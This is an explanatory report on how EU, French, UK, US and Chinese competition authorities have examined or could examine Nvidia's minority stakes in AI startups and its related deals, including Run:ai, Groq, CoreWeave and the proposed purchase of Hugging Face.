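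After the judgment, countries could still use Article 22 for smaller deals if they could review those deals under their own law, as Italy and Denmark could. France had no such power in 2024, so it could no longer use Article 22 for them. This matters more for takeovers of startups than for Nvidia's minority stakes, because Article 22 has only ever covered deals in which control changes hands.

#### Towercast and Philip Morris

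Authorities can also act after a deal. In its *Towercast* judgment of March 2023, the EU court held that a dominant company may abuse its position by taking over another company, even if the deal was too small for merger control. The authority must show that the takeover substantially harms competition, and a stronger market position alone is not enough. Nvidia's apparent dominance makes this route relevant to its acquisitions. Applying it to a small stake would extend the ruling, which concerned a full takeover.

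The Autorité had tested a similar argument in May 2024, in a case about companies that process animal waste. It examined whether mergers below the thresholds could amount to an illegal agreement to divide up territory. It concluded that it could review such mergers under the rules on anticompetitive agreements, but dismissed the case.

The 1987 *Philip Morris* judgment deals directly with minority stakes. Philip Morris had bought part of Rothmans, a competing tobacco company, and two other competitors challenged the Commission's decision to accept the deal. The court held that buying a stake in a competitor is not unlawful in itself, but it can break the rules on anticompetitive agreements if the investor uses it to influence the competitor's commercial conduct. The judges pointed to deals that give the investor control, provide for commercial cooperation or let the investor take control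 later. A stake can be an abuse of dominance only if it gives the investor control or at least some influence over the other company's commercial policy.

The *Philip Morris* judgment supports looking at an investment together with the contracts that accompany it. For CoreWeave, these would include Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity. But *Philip Morris* was about two competitors, while Nvidia and CoreWeave are mostly supplier and customer, so an authority would have to explain how their arrangement shuts out other cloud providers or chipmakers.

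The Autorité mentioned two other legal routes that may suit Nvidia better:

- Abuse of economic dependence, an offence in French law, does not require a dominant position. It concerns a company that exploits a particular business partner's reliance on it, so a startup that cannot easily leave Nvidia's chips might be able to use it.
- An authority reviewing a takeover can take the buyer's minority stakes into account. In 2022 the Autorité cleared a purchase of medical laboratories in the French Caribbean only after the buyer promised not to acquire any stake in a local competitor for ten years. An authority with power to review Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could examine its stakes in Mistral and Cohere in the same way.

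### More public computing power

The Autorité made ten proposals, none of which mentions Nvidia. On computing power, it recommended continued investment in European supercomputers and suggested letting companies use them for a fee while researchers kept priority. Those fees could help pay for the new chips the machines would regularly need. It also wanted public bodies to set criteria for how open the AI models trained on these machines should be.

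Public supercomputers would give developers an alternative to commercial clouds, but not necessarily to Nvidia. Jean Zay, a French supercomputer that researchers have used to train language models, uses Nvidia GPUs. France told the OECD that such machines are also poorly suited to running a finished product, because developers can use them only for a limited time.

Companies consulted in 2024 expected access to computing power to become less of a problem as more chipmakers competed. France reported in November 2025 that GPUs were still difficult to obtain. It again recommended investment in supercomputers and paid access for companies.

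### Would Article 14 make Nvidia disclose its stakes?

Authorities cannot easily judge minority stakes because they often do not know the terms. The Autorité proposed collecting more information under Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This EU law places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platform companies the Commission designates. Article 14 requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned mergers in the digital sector, including those too small for merger control. Under the proposal, they would also have to list their minority stakes in the same sector as the company they were buying.

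The Autorité's proposal would not have reached Nvidia. When the Autorité published it, the gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A company can become a gatekeeper only through services listed in the law, such as search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing, and chips are not on the list. Nvidia sells some cloud services, but the European Commission would have to find that they were an important gateway between businesses and their customers. In November 2025 the Commission opened two DMA investigations into cloud services, both concerning the hyperscalers Amazon and Microsoft.

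Even a gatekeeper would not have to report a minority stake when it bought one, only when it later planned a merger in the same sector. If Nvidia were a gatekeeper, for example, it would not have had to report its 2023 investment in Mistral at the time, but it would have to disclose that stake if it later agreed to buy Hugging Face.

The Autorité also suggested a stricter version, which would require a change in the law. Gatekeepers would have to report every significant minority stake they bought. The Autorité pointed to conditions that the Commission had considered in 2014 and later dropped. Those would have covered stakes of about 20% or more in a competitor, supplier or customer, as well as stakes of 5% to 20% that came with a board seat, the power to block decisions or access to sensitive information.

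Nvidia's 8.7% stake in CoreWeave would fall in the lower range, so Nvidia would have to report it only if it had one of those additional rights. But Nvidia could keep the terms of its stakes private as long as the duty applied only to gatekeepers and no other law required it to reveal them.

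## Has any authority found that Nvidia's conduct or investments broke competition law?

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly made a final finding that Nvidia's conduct or its stakes in AI startups broke competition law. China's regulator came closest, announcing in September 2025 a preliminary finding that Nvidia had breached the terms of an older acquisition unrelated to the startup stakes. French and American investigations of Nvidia's conduct remained open.

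| Authority | Subject | Kind of inquiry | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | CUDA and investments in AI clouds | Conduct | Nearly finished in July 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Deals, stakes and chip sales | Conduct | Open |
| China | Conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | Conduct after a merger | Preliminary finding, September 2025 |
| European Commission | Purchase of Run:ai | Merger review | Cleared, December 2024 |
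| US Justice Department | Groq licence | Possible avoidance of merger review | Open |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Merger inquiry | Open |

### General studies of AI partnerships

Authorities do not accuse anyone of breaking the law in a general study such as Opinion 24-A-05. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a study of this kind in January 2024, when it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships.

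The FTC's staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained consultation rights and a share of revenue, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder to switch cloud providers and could give investors sensitive information. The study did not cover Nvidia's investments. The same concerns would apply to those investments if Nvidia's contracts contain similar terms, but few of the contracts are public.

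In an April 2024 update on AI models, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies controlling important inputs could use such deals to protect their position, but it did not single out any Nvidia investment as unlawful.

At their October 2024 summit, the G7 countries' competition authorities discussed partnerships between large technology companies and innovative ones, and the concentrated control of crucial AI inputs, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Key takeaways from the G7 Competition Summit on Artificial Intelligence* lists chips among the inputs that authorities did not want companies to block rivals from getting.

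The authorities met again in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss AI's key inputs, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). G7 digital ministers had said in May that these would include computing power, data, energy and talent. Such a summit can bring national policies closer together, but it cannot charge or fine a company.

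### The French investigation

The French case began in September 2023, when the Autorité raided a company in the graphics card sector. It did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Nvidia. The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* places the raid within a wider inquiry into cloud computing. Nvidia told its investors that the Autorité had collected information about competition in graphics cards and in cloud services, which fits both descriptions.

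In July 2024, days after adopting its opinion on generative AI, the Autorité was preparing to charge Nvidia, Reuters reported, which no other authority had done. Benoît Cœuré, the Autorité's president, then confirmed that it was investigating the company, according to heise's *AI*. He did not announce charges, and none became public in the following two years.

On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, the general rapporteur, who leads the French competition authority's investigators, said they were "nearing the end of the investigation". They then had to issue a statement of objections or close the case, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. Neither step had become public by early December. On 28 October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) still described Nvidia as facing the French probe.

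If the investigators bring charges, Nvidia can answer them in writing and at a hearing. A separate board then decides whether Nvidia broke the law. The Next Web notes that this stage often takes a year or more, so even charges issued in December 2026 would probably not lead to a decision before the end of 2027.

According to The Next Web, the investigation mainly concerns the industry's reliance on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. The Autorité's 2024 opinion reported other companies' concerns about both. The Autorité has gone beyond reporting these concerns by investigating them, but it has not concluded that they are justified.

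To bring a case over CUDA, the investigators would need to identify something Nvidia did to keep rivals out. Developers' reliance on CUDA would not be enough, because a company can lawfully become dominant by making software that people prefer. One possible example of such conduct is a licence term that forbids users from decompiling CUDA's output to run it on other makers' chips. The Autorité has not said whether it is examining that term. For a case over the investments, it would need evidence that Nvidia gave CoreWeave or similar companies better treatment and that this harmed competition.

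The maximum fine for abuse of dominance is 10% of worldwide annual revenue. For Nvidia, that would be about $46 billion if its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion were sustained for a year. French fines are usually much smaller. The Autorité de la concurrence imposed a total of €379.3 million in 2025, according to its *Benoît Cœuré presents the 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and Apple's share was €150 million.

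The Autorité can order Nvidia to change its behaviour, or accept binding commitments from the company and impose no penalty. A change in behaviour could matter more to rival chipmakers than a fine. Nvidia maintains that it follows competition law and wins customers through the quality of its products.

### The US investigation of Nvidia's conduct

In 2024, the US Justice Department and the FTC agreed that the department would take responsibility for investigating Nvidia, and the FTC for investigating Microsoft and OpenAI. The Nvidia investigation covers the company's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan. It began under President Joe Biden and has continued under Donald Trump.

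The press reported in 2024 that officials were asking whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch suppliers and penalised those that also bought rivals' chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose the product that suits them best. It also denied a report that it had received a subpoena, and said it was happy to answer regulators' questions.

A case about pressure on buyers would be more conventional than one about small shareholdings, because American courts have often dealt with dominant suppliers that punish customers for buying elsewhere. The stakes could still serve as evidence of such pressure, for example if Nvidia had invested in a startup on condition that it use only Nvidia's chips.

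Nvidia's financing of AI clouds drew attention in August 2026. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that Nvidia's arrangements to help neoclouds buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust case. No authority has publicly charged Nvidia over this financing. Much would depend on the conditions attached, since a loan guarantee that leaves a cloud company free to buy AMD's chips is easier to defend than one that requires it to buy Nvidia's.

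### China's preliminary finding

In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment connects the computers in a data centre. China approved the purchase on conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not force them to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment together. *Nvidia a promis à la Chine de garder une technologie clé* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that Nvidia also agreed to keep a strategic technology out of the United States.

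China's market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions and China's competition law, but it did not explain how and said it would investigate further. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

The finding provides little evidence about competition between AI developers. US export controls had stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chips, which may have made the supply conditions impossible to meet. The regulator also announced the finding during trade talks between the two countries. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its competition investigations of American chip companies.

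### Why the stakes of 2023 and 2024 largely escaped review

European merger control did not apply to most of Nvidia's stakes because they gave Nvidia no control over the startups. The UK has a lower threshold, "material influence" over a company's policy, but in May 2024 the CMA still decided that Microsoft's small investment in Mistral did not qualify for a merger review. Later that year it reached the same result on Amazon's and Google's much larger investments in Anthropic. Nvidia's stakes in developers would probably have fallen outside the rules too, unless they came with unusual rights.

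The United States requires advance notice of many share purchases, even when control does not change hands. The minimum value was $111.4 million in 2023 and $119.5 million in 2024, and some passive investments are exempt. Most of Nvidia's purchases were probably too small to require notice. It spent $872 million in the nine months to October 2023, and S&P Global counted 38 rounds that year, for an average of roughly $23 million per round, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same period. Nvidia's reported $100 million investment in OpenAI in October 2024 was also below the minimum. Filings are confidential, so Nvidia may have reported some larger stakes without the public knowing.

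An authority can still challenge a stake after it is bought. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The court held that the shareholding threatened competition because it could help du Pont win General Motors' business over other suppliers. Du Pont, like Nvidia, was a supplier with a minority stake in a customer. But its 23% gave it far more influence than Nvidia is likely to get from a small stake in a startup, and Nvidia's customers often had few other chips to choose from anyway.

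France has also begun to penalise deals that were too small for advance review. In 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence fined the medical booking company Doctolib, in part for a predatory acquisition, the first time it had fined a company for one. The Autorité says that in October 2026 it penalised a merger below the review thresholds as an anticompetitive agreement for the first time, in a case about medical waste on the island of La Réunion. Both cases concerned mergers, and neither shows that a small stake would be enough for a penalty.

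### Run:ai

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai shows that authorities can examine a small deal when control changes hands. Run:ai, an Israeli company, made software that shares a group of GPUs between users and tasks. Nvidia agreed to buy it in April 2024 for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's revenue was too low for an automatic EU review, but Italy referred the purchase to the European Commission under Article 22.

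The European Commission considered whether buying Run:ai would lead Nvidia to make its GPUs work less well with software that competed with Run:ai's. It found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs. But Run:ai had no significant position in its own market, and customers had credible alternatives, so the Commission cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia nevertheless went to the EU's General Court to challenge the Commission's right to accept Italy's referral of the case.

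The Commission agrees with the Autorité about Nvidia's dominance, and it reached its view while reviewing an actual deal. But it made no finding that Nvidia had abused its position.

### The Groq licence

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a finished AI model, and so competes with Nvidia. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology and hire several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, without buying the company.

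The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid a merger review. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to New York Times reporting cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

Nvidia's defence rests on the licence being non-exclusive, which means Groq can sell the same technology to others. American authorities may treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets. Groq also still exists, and its engineers are free to work elsewhere. The government would have to argue that the licence and the hiring together had the effect of a merger because Groq could no longer compete as before. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed", which defends the result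 but does not explain why Nvidia chose to license and hire instead of buying the company.

When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, Britain's CMA decided that the arrangement counted as a merger despite its form, then cleared it because it did not expect serious harm to competition. American officials could take a similar approach to Groq, but only long after the staff had moved.

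Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. The penalty for failing to report a merger is a little over $50,000 a day. A full year of fines would cost Nvidia about $20 million, or 0.1% of what it paid, so a fine alone would do little to discourage similar deals.

### Hugging Face

Nvidia's proposed purchase of Hugging Face is the deal most relevant to its startup stakes, because Nvidia has been a minority shareholder since the 2023 funding round. In September 2026 it agreed to buy the whole company for $12.9 billion. The purchase would give Nvidia control, so authorities can apply merger rules that largely did not apply to the original stake.

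The Justice Department wants to know whether owning Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Reuters reporting that Stan cites. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* adds that the company also sells AI infrastructure, which connects it directly to the computing market.

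Hugging Face's software helps developers run the same model on different makers' chips. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, the platform could improve support for Nvidia's GPUs before AMD's or Google's chips. It could also give more prominence to models that run best on Nvidia's hardware, or give Nvidia data on which models and chips are becoming popular before its rivals find out. Developers might then stay with Nvidia even if another chip offered better value.

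Much of Hugging Face's software is open source, however, so rivals can copy it and keep it working on their own chips. Developers can also publish their models on other sites, but they might not, because a site that already has most of the models and users is hard to replace. Officials would have to judge how quickly developers could leave if Nvidia began to favour its own products.

Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open. The promise would be worth more as a binding condition with someone to enforce it, especially if it covered both access to the site and support for rival chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the department's questions, and Hugging Face did not respond. The department also declined to comment, but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

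Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It also has a stake in Reflection AI, which develops open models, and is in talks about a larger investment or a takeover. A takeover would give authorities another chance to review Nvidia's purchase of a company it first backed as a minority shareholder.
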